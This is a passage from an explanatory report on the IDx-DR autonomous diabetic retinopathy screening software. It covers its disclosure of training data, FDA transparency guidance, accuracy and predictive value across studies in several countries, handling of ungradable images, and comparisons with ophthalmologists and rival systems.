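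A stronger reply is that a prospective trial is better evidence than an explanation. An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, whereas a trial measures the error rate. Oakden-Rayner may partly agree, since the doctoral thesis Oakden-Rayner (2022) includes a paper called "The false hope of explainable AI" and another on auditing medical algorithms. The mammography example also supports this reply, since researchers found the problem by studying results in patients, not by reading code. But a trial is evidence only about the software version, camera and kinds of people tested. For other versions, cameras or patients, information about how the developers built the software becomes more valuable.

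Secrecy also protects the company's investment, since a rival with the trained model could skip years of development. That rival would still need its own FDA clearance. The makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS each ran their own prospective trials, even though they used IDx-DR as the predicate. Protecting the investment is a good reason to withhold the code and the trained filters, but a weak reason to withhold a table of the ages, races and countries of the people in the training data, because nobody could rebuild the software from that table.

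In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Digital Diagnostics also takes the position that the creator of an autonomous AI assumes medical liability for it. This gives the company a reason to find errors early. However, a patient who sued would have to show that the software was at fault, and Sundholm argues that existing liability law is poorly suited to harm from opaque AI. Secrecy therefore makes the company's promise of liability somewhat less valuable to patients.

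### How does IDx-DR compare with other eye-imaging AI?

IDx-DR has an unusually good public record compared with its competitors. Ong and colleagues found 36 AI products, from 28 manufacturers, that analyse eye images and have approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Seven (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence of how well they performed, and another eight had only one study. The companies may have unpublished studies, but doctors choosing a product can't read them.

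The published research had large gaps too. The 131 studies covered 192 sets of patients or images, but reported ethnicity for only 21% of those sets. Just over a third of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. The AI's results affected patients' care in only 11 studies. When the reviewers asked manufacturers for missing details, 18 of the 28 did not reply.

Ong and colleagues single out IDx-DR as an example of a device with high-quality evidence, citing studies in many countries and settings. Their co-author Keane had criticised the size of the pivotal trial in 2018. The praise is meaningful, but the review recorded what kinds of studies existed and did not assess how rigorous they were.

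The public knows more about IDx-DR than about most rivals partly because the company sought approval in the United States. The FDA was the only one of the three regulators to publish details of the trials behind its decisions. It had authorised three products, all after prospective trials at several sites. Thirty-five of the 36 products had European approval, and some of those approvals relied on old images instead of new patients.

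### What does the FDA now expect companies to disclose?

The FDA asks for more openness than it did in 2018, mostly through advice. In June 2024, it published guiding principles on transparency for machine learning devices with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles encourage companies to tell users about a device's performance, its known limits and, where possible, how it reaches a result.

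The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific. It recommends that a company's public summary describe the training and test data, including patient demographics, and explain how the company will update the model. It also suggests including a "model card", a short standard description of what a model does and how well it works. The guidance does not bind companies.

Leo Celi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues argue that developers should disclose how they trained and tested their models, according to PLOS's *Scientists argue for more FDA oversight of healthcare AI tools* (2025). Ong and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to publish their clinical evidence, from development through to use in clinics.

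The binding requirements for retinal software are still the special controls that the FDA wrote for IDx-DR, which don't require a public description of the training data. If Digital Diagnostics followed the FDA's 2025 draft guidance in its next submission, it would fill the largest gap in the public record without releasing any code.

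## How accurate has the system been since the trial?

Since the pivotal trial, researchers in Europe and the United States have published results on more than 7,000 people, with sensitivity ranging from 68% to 100% and specificity from 47% to 94%. Some of this variation may come from differences between software versions, but much of it comes from how the researchers defined disease and who graded the photographs. The share of positive results that are correct varies even more, mostly because the prevalence of disease differed between studies.

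### Why the Hoorn study has two answers

Van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device*, ran IDx-DR 2.0 on retinal photographs taken by the Hoorn Diabetes Care System in the Netherlands, which treats people with type 2 diabetes. Three retina specialists graded the same photographs independently. Of the 1,415 people in the study, 898 had photographs that both the specialists and the software rated good enough to grade.

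The researchers scored the software against the five-step International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale (ICDR) and the EURODIAB scale, which comes from a European study of diabetes.

| | EURODIAB | ICDR |
|---|---|---|
| People with referable DR | 22 | 73 |
| Flagged by IDx-DR | 20 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 68% |
| Specificity | 84% | 86% |
| PPV | 12% | 30% |
| NPV | 100% | 97% |

The software's output was the same in both columns, and the published percentages all fit a total of about 164 flagged people under either scheme. The number of people who counted as having referable disease changed with the scheme the specialists used.

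The ICDR threshold for referable disease is low, since a single bleed is enough to make DR moderate and therefore referable. The EURODIAB threshold in this study was higher. If the 22 people who met it were also among the 73 who met the ICDR threshold, ICDR added 51 people, and IDx-DR flagged about 30 of them. These 51 presumably had the mildest referable disease, such as a few small bleeds. They make up 70% of the ICDR disease group, so missing about 20 of them lowers sensitivity sharply. Specificity hardly changes, because 51 is small compared with the more than 800 people without referable disease.

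The 68% is more comparable to the trial's 87%, because moderate DR on the ICDR scale and mtmDR both begin at ETDRS level 35. Its confidence interval is wide (56% to 79%). The pattern matches the trial, in which all 25 missed cases were at level 35. Secondary accounts sometimes omit the 68% figure. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, gives the Dutch sensitivity as 79% to 91%.

The specialists also disagreed with each other. Their specific agreement, roughly the chance that a second grader confirms a first grader's finding, was between 40% and 61%. According to Richtlijnendatabase's Dutch guideline on DR, *Diabetische retinopathie*, individual graders in the Hoorn study had sensitivities of 63% to 92%.

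Grading errors like these can lower the measured sensitivity of even perfect software. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 people have referable DR, and that the graders find all 40 but also wrongly diagnose 10 healthy people. Perfect software would flag only the 40, but the other 10 would count as missed cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 80%. Such errors matter most where disease is rare, because a few of them can make up a large share of the people graded as having it.

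*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) gives a sensitivity of only about 62% to 64% for vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy (vtDR) in the Hoorn results. The European software reports severity, so a person with vtDR could receive the result "moderate", which counts as a miss for vtDR, and still get a referral. Under EURODIAB, the software missed only two people with any referable disease, so at most two people with vtDR went without a referral.

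### Primary care in the Netherlands and Spain

A second Dutch study produced fewer false alarms than any other. Verbraak and colleagues tested IDx-DR-EU-2.1 on 1,616 people with type 2 diabetes in a primary care screening programme. The reading centre of the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch health study, provided the reference standard. Sensitivity for mtmDR was 79.4% (interval 66.5% to 87.9%) and specificity was 93.8%.

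For vtDR, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 97.8%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 77.1%, which implies that fewer than 20 people had vtDR. Abràmoff was a co-author of both Dutch studies.

Shah, Clarida and colleagues (2021) compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists' grading of photographs from 2,680 people in Valencia, Spain. The ophthalmologists found referable DR in 111 of them (4.1%). The software flagged all 111, but its specificity was 81.8%, so it also flagged about 467 people without referable disease, and only about one in five of its positive results was correct.

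### What a human overread can and can't catch

*Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* (Mehra et al., 2022), from the Mayo Clinic, is the largest American series since the trial. It covers 1,052 consecutive adults whom primary care staff screened over 18 months. Human graders then checked every patient's photographs.

In Seminara's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, IDx-DR returned a result for 965 people, flagging 138 and clearing 827. Against the overread, sensitivity was 100%, specificity 89.2%, positive predictive value 27.5% and negative predictive value 100%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct positives, 100 false alarms and no missed cases.

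The perfect sensitivity is limited evidence of accuracy because the graders and the software examined the same photographs. A patient whose only sign of disease was a bleed outside the frame, or swelling visible only on an OCT scan, would count as a correct negative. The result shows only that the software missed no disease that the graders found in those photographs. The trial's wider stereo photographs could reveal errors that regrading the software's own photographs could not. The Mayo sample also included only 38 people with disease, and identifying all of them correctly is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 91%.

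A Polish study had a similar result. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, used photographs of 758 people from diabetes clinics in Poznań. Three graders read each person's photographs, and the majority decided the grade. IDx-DR flagged 141 of the 142 people with referable DR, a sensitivity of 99.3%. It also flagged 191 of the 616 others, for a specificity of 69.0%. The paper's abstract gives a PPV of 48.1%, but its counts (141 of 332) give 42.5%. Here too, the researchers had only photographs that IDx-DR had already accepted, which probably favoured the software. The group's earlier comparison on 807 Polish patients found almost the same accuracy, with 99% sensitivity and 68% specificity.

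Sedova, Hajdu and colleagues (2022) in Vienna directly tested whether disease outside the area IDx-DR photographs matters. For *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients*, they ran IDx-DR 2.2 on 54 people with diabetes who had no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of DR. They then photographed the same eyes with an ultra-widefield camera, which can capture up to 200 degrees, or about 82% of the retina.

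Two retina specialists graded each wide image twice, first with everything masked except the area that the seven standard ETDRS photographs would cover, and then with the whole image visible.

| Reference standard | Flagged, of those with moderate or worse DR | Cleared, of those with no or mild DR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard seven-field area | 20 of 20 (100%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Whole ultra-widefield image | 21 of 22 (95%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

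With the wider view, specialists added two people to the disease group, and IDx-DR missed one of them. That person had bleeding at the edge of the retina, outside both the software's photographs and the standard seven fields. The specialists raised the grade of 12 of 107 eyes when they could see the periphery, but only five of these moved from mild to moderate.

So the software missed one of 22 cases because of its narrow view. This is mildly reassuring, though a sample of 54 is too small to show precisely how often this happens. Sedova and colleagues also point out that doctors don't yet know how much lesions at the edge of the retina affect a patient's prognosis. The study doesn't show how well the software detects DME, because the researchers excluded people who had it.

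### Why most positive results at the Mayo Clinic were wrong

In the pivotal trial, 72.7% of positive results were correct, compared with 27.5% at the Mayo Clinic. The software recognised people without mtmDR about equally well in both groups, with a specificity of 89.5% in the trial and 89.2% at Mayo. The difference comes almost entirely from prevalence. In the trial, 24.2% of the people analysed had mtmDR, compared with 3.9% of the Mayo patients with a result (38 of 965).

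Three numbers determine PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all patients who are correctly positive. The bottom line adds the share who are falsely positive.

If IDx-DR had performed at the Mayo Clinic exactly as it did in the trial, with a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, it would have correctly flagged about 33 of the 38 people with mtmDR and wrongly flagged about 97 of the other 927. Only 33 of its 130 positives would have been correct, a PPV of about 25%, which is very close to the PPV that Mehra and colleagues observed.

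The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 people at several levels of prevalence, always with the trial's sensitivity and specificity.

| Share with mtmDR | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (Mayo Clinic) | 34 | 101 | 5 | 25% |
| 10% | 87 | 94 | 13 | 48% |
| 20% | 175 | 84 | 25 | 68% |
| 24.2% (pivotal trial) | 211 | 79 | 31 | 73% |

The number of false alarms changes little from row to row because most people in every row are healthy. Correct positives and missed cases both rise sixfold.

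The Dutch guideline also contrasts the 23.8% prevalence reported in the trial paper with 7.2% in a study of routine screening. The 7.2% includes people whose photographs nobody could grade.

In one Polish screening programme, Polish specialists graded part of the sample and found referable DR in about 8% of people, while graders in India read the rest and found it in about a quarter. IDx-DR's specificity was 69% in both parts, but its PPV was higher where graders found more referable DR, at 53% compared with 22%. The paper doesn't establish whether the gap in referable DR rates was due to the patients or the graders.

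The test can still be useful when its PPV is low. At the Mayo Clinic, sending the 138 flagged patients to an eye doctor would have found all 38 cases that the graders saw, with between three and four appointments per case. Without a test, finding those cases would have meant examining all 965 patients. But a doctor who tells a patient there about a positive result should explain that it is more likely to be wrong than right.

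### Why does specificity vary so much?

Prevalence can't explain the differences in specificity, because specificity is calculated only from people without the disease. The table compares the studies, using the ICDR scores for Hoorn and the whole ultra-widefield image for Vienna.

| Setting | People | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoorn, Netherlands | 898 | 68% | 86% |
| Dutch primary care | 1,616 | 79.4% | 93.8% |
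| Valencia, Spain | 2,680 | 100% | 81.8% |
| Vienna, Austria | 54 | 95% | 47% |
| Mayo Clinic, United States | 965 | 100% | 89.2% |
| Poznań, Poland | 758 | 99.3% | 69.0% |

The software missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms in the Dutch studies than in those from Spain, Austria and Poland, where it missed almost none. Differences in how strictly graders diagnosed the disease could produce this pattern even if the software behaved identically everywhere. A lenient grader overlooks faint lesions and diagnoses only the obvious cases, which the software finds easily. When the software also flags the fainter cases, they count as false alarms.

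There is good evidence that graders vary this much. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* describes three Polish retina specialists who read photographs from 335 screening visits without special training in grading. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, were 0.52, 0.78 and 0.61. Thirty-six patients were graded above mild, and the three specialists agreed on the severity of only two. In the 2024 Polish study, agreement among all three graders was also modest, with a kappa of 0.44 for the Polish group and 0.54 for the Indian one.

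Lenient grading is probably only part of the explanation, because the European version of IDx-DR also tends to overstate severity. In Poznań it gave its most severe result to 161 people, while graders found sight-threatening disease in 36. In Vienna it reported vtDR in 10 people, but specialists graded only one as severe, and the researchers had already used OCT scans to exclude anyone with DME. A grader might overlook a tiny bleed, but specialists are less likely to have missed severe disease in nine of 54 people. At a German hospital, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that the software overestimated severity in 41.0% of patients with a result and underestimated it in 4.8%.

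The Polish and Dutch researchers may also have tested software with different thresholds, which could explain the gap between their results. The thresholds are secret, and the 2024 Polish paper has an unfilled placeholder, "vx.y.z", in place of the version number.

Accuracy may also depend on age. *The SEE Study* tested IDx-DR on 310 people with diabetes aged 5 to 21, an age group the FDA's 2018 authorisation did not cover. The software gave a result for 302 of them. Specificity was 79.3%, compared with about 90% among the adults in the trial. This fits the trial researchers' view that young people's shiny retinas cause false alarms.

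In the same group, the software detected six of the seven people who had the disease, a sensitivity of 85.7% (confidence interval 42.1% to 99.6%). With so few cases, the study gives almost no information about how often the software misses disease in young people. Because so few people in the group had the disease, only about 9% of positive results would have been correct.

Better reference images would help show how many of the apparent false alarms are errors. Researchers could examine the people IDx-DR flags, and a sample of those it clears, with stereo photography and OCT, as the pivotal trial did. If these images confirmed many of the cases that IDx-DR flagged but ordinary graders did not, the low specificities in Poland and Spain would reflect the graders' errors more than the software's.

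### What do the pooled estimates hide?

In their meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 13 studies of IDx-DR with 13,233 participants. They estimated a sensitivity of 95% (interval 82% to 99%) and a specificity of 91% (interval 84% to 95%).

These figures are higher than the trial's 87.4% and 89.5%, but they aren't better evidence. The studies define disease differently, and the Hoorn results show that this choice alone can change sensitivity by 23 percentage points. Several used graders who saw only the photographs the software analysed, which tends to make sensitivity look higher than it would against the trial's reference standard. Adding more participants reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a weakness that many of the studies share.

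The intervals show the uncertainty about the average across studies, so results at a single new clinic could fall well outside them, as specificity did in Poznań and Vienna. A pooled PPV would be even less useful to a clinic, since it would average over clinics where the disease is common and clinics where it is rare.

Reviews of retinal AI in general provide less direct evidence about IDx-DR. *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 prospective studies of various systems. The AUC was 0.959 for referable DR and 0.974 for vision-threatening DR. This shows that the technology generally separates diseased from healthy eyes well, but the pooled AUC does not measure how accurate any one system is at its fixed threshold.

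Ran and colleagues also found that accuracy for referable DR varied significantly between studies with the grading criteria, the reference standard, the use of eye drops and the control of image quality, among other factors. So the differences that complicate comparisons between IDx-DR studies also affect studies of other systems.

An earlier review, *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (Uy, Fielding and colleagues, 2023), pooled prospective studies from China, India and Australia and found a sensitivity of 95.3% per patient. One Chinese study supplied 40,665 of the 45,785 patients, and its sensitivity was only 83.3%, according to Ansari and colleagues. The pooled figure is much higher because the method doesn't weight studies simply by their size, so small studies with excellent results can outweigh a large, weaker one. The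 review also excluded photographs that nobody could grade. All the systems it covered used whole-image networks, so it provides no direct evidence on the lesion detectors in IDx-DR.

### Is this accurate enough for screening?

Uy and colleagues cite two targets for screening programmes. The British National Institute for Clinical Excellence called for a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%. The target in the St Vincent Declaration, a European statement on diabetes care, was a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%.

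No study in the table reaches a specificity of 95%. The Dutch primary care study has a specificity above 90%, but its sensitivity of 79.4% falls just short of the target. The American, Spanish, Austrian and Polish studies meet the sensitivity target but not the specificity target. The pooled estimate for IDx-DR, 95% and 91%, meets the St Vincent target, although none of these six studies does individually.

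A Danish guideline group led by Jakob Grauslund judged, in effect, that automated screening wasn't ready. Verbraak, Schmidt-Erfurth and colleagues disputed this in *Is automated screening for diabetic retinopathy indeed not yet ready* (2019). Abràmoff signed it, as did Grzybowski, who later led the Polish study.

The Dutch guideline prioritizes sensitivity because an eye doctor never sees the people whom the software wrongly clears. Under the guideline, automated grading should be at least about as sensitive as human graders in routine screening. By that standard, the false alarms in Poland matter less than the 23 people with referable disease whom IDx-DR cleared in Hoorn.

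## How often does it give no result, and what happens then?

IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of people in the pivotal trial and for 63.4% of patients at a German hospital. Most of the gap probably comes from how the operators took the photographs. Those in the trial could retake them and use eye drops, while those at the German hospital could do neither.

Missing results matter more for an autonomous test than for an assistive one. A retina specialist who can't see enough in a photograph can examine the eye directly. In a primary care office, nobody reads the photographs that IDx-DR rejects, so a patient without a result has had no retinal examination unless the staff arrange one. Accuracy figures that leave these patients out can also make a test look better than it is, because software could avoid most mistakes by rejecting every difficult photograph.

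### How missing results change the sensitivity

IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 people in the trial whose reference images the Wisconsin readers could grade, according to Abràmoff and colleagues.

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mtmDR detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| mtmDR not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

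The published sensitivity of about 87% covers only the 198 people with mtmDR who got a result. What a clinic achieves also depends on the other ten. If they go home without any further examination, 173 of the 208 people with mtmDR get a referral, or 83.2%. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 get one, or 88.0%. That policy also sends 23 people without mtmDR to an eye doctor, so specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%. (With the FDA's 2022 counts, the two sensitivities are 85.2% and 87.7%.)

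*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter convention called "intention to diagnose", which counts an unreadable test as a miss if the person has the disease and as a false alarm if not. For the trial, this gives a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 86.3%. A clinic with a consistent policy for unreadable tests would do better on at least one of these measures, because referring these people catches those who have the disease and not referring them causes no false alarms.

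Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on the problem. They treat the worst-case calculation as a biased lower bound, but warn that excluding people without a result can also bias the estimate. The size of the bias depends on whether the reason for the missing result is related to the disease. In the trial, 4.8% of people with mtmDR got no result, compared with 3.6% of people without it. The first figure represents only ten people, so chance could easily explain the difference.

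Later studies often exclude patients whose photographs IDx-DR rejects. In Poznań, Grzybowski and colleagues excluded 84 such patients and reported a sensitivity of 99.3% for the rest. If referable disease was as common among the 84 as among the others, about 16 of them had it. Counting those 16 as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 89%.

### What should the clinic do?

Under the label, a clinic that gets no result for a patient should immediately retest the patient or refer them to an eye care provider, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* repeats this instruction and adds that some patients may need tropicamide, the drug in the trial's eye drops.

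A patient who still gets "insufficient quality" instead of a result after dilation should see an eye care provider, just as a patient with a positive result should. This is because, according to the label, the patient may have vision-threatening DR or another problem, such as a cataract. A bleed into the vitreous can also hide the retina from the camera.

The 88.0% figure therefore applies to a clinic that follows the label, but only if every patient without a result goes to the eye doctor. A patient who hears that the test didn't work may feel less urgency than one who hears that it found disease. The trial did not measure how many of the patients without a result went to the eye doctor.

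### How much depends on eye drops?

Abràmoff and colleagues report that 23.6% of participants in the trial needed dilation to get a result. Without it, 64.7% got a result from the first set of photographs, 8.5% from the second and 3.2% from the third. Another 19.7% got a result from the first set taken after dilation, and the remaining 3.9% needed more attempts.

These shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the 33 people who never got a result. If so, about 530 of the 852 people (62%) got a result on the first attempt, and about 626 (73%) got one without drops. The Mayo Clinic's telemedicine programme relied on drops even more. According to Seminara, 55.1% of its patients had gradable images before dilation and 91.7% had them after it.

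Dilation slows the clinic down, because staff may have to wait up to 30 minutes for the pupils to widen. Abràmoff and colleagues accept that it could make the system harder to use on a large scale in some settings. But in the earlier example of 1,000 people from ordinary recruitment, a clinic that used drops and followed the label would refer about 270 people, compared with about 440 without drops. About 265 of those 440 would be referred only because they had no result.

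### A hospital that used no drops

Hunfeld and colleagues tested the European version of IDx-DR on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, in north-east Germany, between February 2020 and November 2021. The patients were 8 to 92 years old, with an average age of 52, and about half had type 1 diabetes. An eye doctor sees patients at the hospital only once a week, so an autonomous test could be useful there.

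Trained assistants photographed the patients through undilated pupils. The protocol did not allow them to take another set of photographs after sending one to the software. The researchers wanted to imitate a busy clinic without an ophthalmologist. They also wanted to avoid the small risk that dilation causes acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure, which happened to two of 6,760 people in a Dutch study they cite. Two days later, an ophthalmologist dilated each patient's pupils and examined both eyes to provide the reference standard.

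| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable set of photographs | 92 | 10.5% |
| Software rejected the photographs | 228 | 26.1% |
| Disease result | 555 | 63.4% |

The software's quality check doesn't seem to have been unusually strict. Ophthalmologists who later judged the same photographs could read only 5.1% that the software had rejected, and they rejected 2.8% that it had accepted.

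Age and pupil size differed clearly between the three groups. The researchers measured pupils in 141 patients.

| | Disease result | Photographs rejected | No usable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 46.4 years | 61.0 years | 63.9 years |
| Average pupil width | 4.28 mm | 3.49 mm | 2.65 mm |

Only 32% of patients with a pupil narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. Few patients had a cataract that obscured the retina, but the software rejected the photographs of about 60% of those who did.

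The failure rate also depended on the equipment and staff. The hospital used a Zeiss camera for 47 patients, and 40% of them had no usable set of photographs. One nurse failed to get a set from 15.8% of 474 patients, and another from 3.3% of 212. A medical student got photographs from all 86 patients, but the software rejected 46.9% of the student's examinations on the first day, none by the fourth day, and 18.8% after a break of 196 days. This is one person's record, but it suggests that a single training session may not be enough for staff who use the camera only occasionally.

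Each of these comparisons covers only one factor. Older people tend to have narrower pupils and cloudier lenses, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of age from the effects of pupil size and lens cloudiness.

### How well did the results agree with the examination?

Among patients with both a result and an examination, IDx-DR gave the same grade as the ophthalmologist in 54.2% of cases. It overestimated the grade in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%. Kappa was 0.28.

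The 4.8% amounts to 26 patients. For 23 of them, an ophthalmologist who graded the photographs also gave a milder grade than the examination had, so some of the disease was probably outside the area photographed. Only two of the 26 had severe DR.

The 41.0% overstates the practical problem because it includes people with healthy retinas whom the software graded as mild, and a mild result does not lead to a referral. The reference standard was also a single ophthalmologist's examination. Direct examination misses many early cases, so some of the people whose disease the software seemed to overestimate may have had lesions that the ophthalmologist overlooked.

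Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the system, especially because of false positives. Someone trained to read the photographs could probably catch some of these. Supervision would help much less with missing results, because the ophthalmologists couldn't read most of the rejected photographs either. Dilating the pupils, retaking the photographs or referring the patient would help more.

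### The same hospital with three ways of counting

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, analysed 1,716 patients the hospital treated between February 2020 and December 2023. That period includes all of the Hunfeld study, so the two are not independent evidence. Again, no patient received drops, and 66.7% got a result.

The published percentages imply the following counts of people with moderate or severe DR, which corresponds roughly to mtmDR.

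| How the count treats "no result" | Sensitivity in the pivotal trial | Sensitivity at Karlsburg |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 90.2% (165 of 183) |
| As a miss | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 52.7% (165 of 313) |
| As a referral | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 94.2% (295 of 313) |

How to count patients without a result makes little difference when they are 4% of the total, but a large difference when they are a third. The software performed similarly in the two studies on the photographs it accepted. Poschkamp and colleagues emphasise the fall to 52.7%, which applies to a clinic that does nothing for patients without a result.

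A clinic that referred every patient without a result would catch more disease than the trial did, but it would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an eye doctor, 571 of them because they had no result. That is still 47.5% fewer examinations than if everyone saw an ophthalmologist, and IDx-DR would wrongly clear two people with severe DR.

Missing results were also more common at Karlsburg among people with moderate or severe DR. Of these 313 people, 130 (42%) got no result, compared with 441 of the other 1,403 (31%). Excluding people without a result from the analysis therefore removed a larger share of those who needed treatment or closer follow-up than of the others.

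### How far was this from American practice?

Unlike the US instructions, the German protocol ruled out drops and retakes, and it did not apply the label's limits on camera, age and earlier eye treatment. About 100 of the patients had already had laser treatment, and roughly a third of them had no usable set of photographs.

The trial's first attempts are a fairer comparison, because they also involved no drops or retakes. About 62% of people in the trial got a result on the first attempt, close to the 63.4% at Karlsburg. The match may be partly luck, since the German patients were younger but had more eye disease. Still, it suggests that the American figure of 96.1% depends heavily on the retakes and drops that followed.

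So the German studies are useful evidence about clinics that don't follow the label in full, for instance because staff are short of time or reluctant to give eye drops, but poor evidence about clinics that do. The share of ungradable images also varies widely among other retinal AI programmes. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, cites three studies in which between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable, and another in which the software rejected 36% and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

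### Who goes without a result?

The 73 trial participants whom the researchers could not analyse included a disproportionate number of older people and people with cloudy lenses. Some of the 73 were missing a reference grading, not an IDx-DR result, so the rates below are only a rough guide to how often the software fails to give a result.

| Group in the trial | People | Could not be analysed |
|---|---|---|
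| Under 65 | 604 | 6.3% |
| 65 and over | 288 | 12.2% |
| Clear or artificial lenses | 772 | 4.9% |
| Clouded lenses, or lens photographs nobody could grade | 120 | 29.2% |

Dilating drops narrow the gap between older and younger patients but do not close it. At the Mayo Clinic, 31.0% of patients aged 70 or over had gradable photographs without dilation, compared with 61.9% of younger patients. With dilation where needed, the figures were 85.3% and 93.5%. Photographs of young people are usually gradable without drops. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a trial that used none because pilot studies had found them unnecessary at that age.

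People with only one eye can't supply a complete set of photographs, however clear the images are, because IDx-DR needs two of each eye.

Referral can still help these patients, particularly those with cataracts, which surgeons can remove. But it requires the trip to an eye doctor that testing in primary care was meant to spare people. An older patient with narrow pupils who has been missing eye appointments may simply be told again to see an eye doctor.

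## How does it compare with clinicians and with rival systems?

IDx-DR probably finds more mtmDR than ophthalmologists do when they examine the eye directly, but it also raises more false alarms. It is unclear how it compares with its competitors. EyeArt and AEYE-DS, which the FDA has also cleared, both reported higher sensitivity in their own trials, but those trials differed from IDx-DR's in ways that affect the results. Two large studies ran several companies' software on the same photographs, but neither included IDx-DR.

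### How many cases do eye doctors find?

Abràmoff and colleagues compare IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity with three older studies, in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The reference standard in all three studies was stereo photographs graded on the ETDRS scale.

These studies mainly tested cameras. The 33% comes from a 1993 comparison of four screening methods: examination by an ophthalmologist, examination by a physician's assistant, one photograph without eye drops, and three photographs with them. The 34% comes from a 2002 test of single photographs, and the 73% from a 2004 test of two digital-video systems. The two later studies used the doctor's examination as one of the standards for judging the camera.

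The comparison favours IDx-DR because the reference standard was based on photographs, which the software also uses, and because the trial paper reports only the doctors' sensitivity, not how rarely they raise false alarms. The doctors' figures also come from different patients, since no ophthalmologist examined the participants in IDx-DR's trial as part of the study.

Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, although they tested EyeArt instead of IDx-DR. They used 521 participants from EyeArt's pivotal trial who had also had a dilated examination by an ophthalmologist. The Wisconsin reading centre graded stereo photographs of the same eyes.

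| Who judged the eyes | Eyes with mtmDR detected | Eyes without mtmDR cleared |
|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 35 of 170 (20.6%) | 607 of 608 (99.8%) |
| EyeArt, same eyes | 164 of 170 (96.5%) | 525 of 608 (86.3%) |
| Retina specialists | 22 of 37 (59.5%) | 182 of 184 (98.9%) |
| EyeArt, same eyes | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 162 of 184 (88.0%) |

The retina specialists' main error was grading moderate DR as mild. The distinction can depend on whether a red dot is a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which is easier to judge in a photograph than during an examination. The specialists missed no vtDR. A patient wrongly graded as mild is also already seeing an eye doctor, who would normally want to see them again within a year.

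The general ophthalmologists made more serious mistakes. Of the 134 eyes with mtmDR that they wrongly cleared, 26 had vtDR and five had proliferative disease, out of 11 proliferative eyes in the study. Two centres accounted for 90 of the 134, so the 20.6% figure may reflect a few practices more than ophthalmologists in general.

Some of the trial paper's authors worked for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt. But the Wisconsin graders did not see EyeArt's results, and the low figures for doctors agree with two of the three older studies, so the paper's broad claim holds up, at least for sensitivity.

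### IDx-DR and retina specialists at Stanford

Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared IDx-DR with specialists who read photographs remotely, in a screening programme at seven clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. For 18 months, retina specialists read the photographs from 790 visits. IDx-DR then replaced them for a year, covering 1,222 visits with the same camera model and largely the same staff. Instead of receiving eye drops, patients sat in a dark room for two minutes with their eyes closed to let their pupils widen.

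The specialists diagnosed mtmDR in 5.6% of visits with readable photographs, whereas IDx-DR reported it in 19.0%. To check the diagnoses, the researchers looked at patients who later had an in-person examination by a retina specialist, with an OCT scan. They also had a panel of specialists read photographs from the IDx-DR period. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Method | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
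|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 95.5%, 21 of 22 (86.7% to 100%) | 60.3%, 35 of 58 (47.7% to 72.9%) |
| Panel reading the photographs | 69.5%, 16 of 23 (50.7% to 88.3%) | 96.9%, 96 of 99 (93.5% to 100%) |

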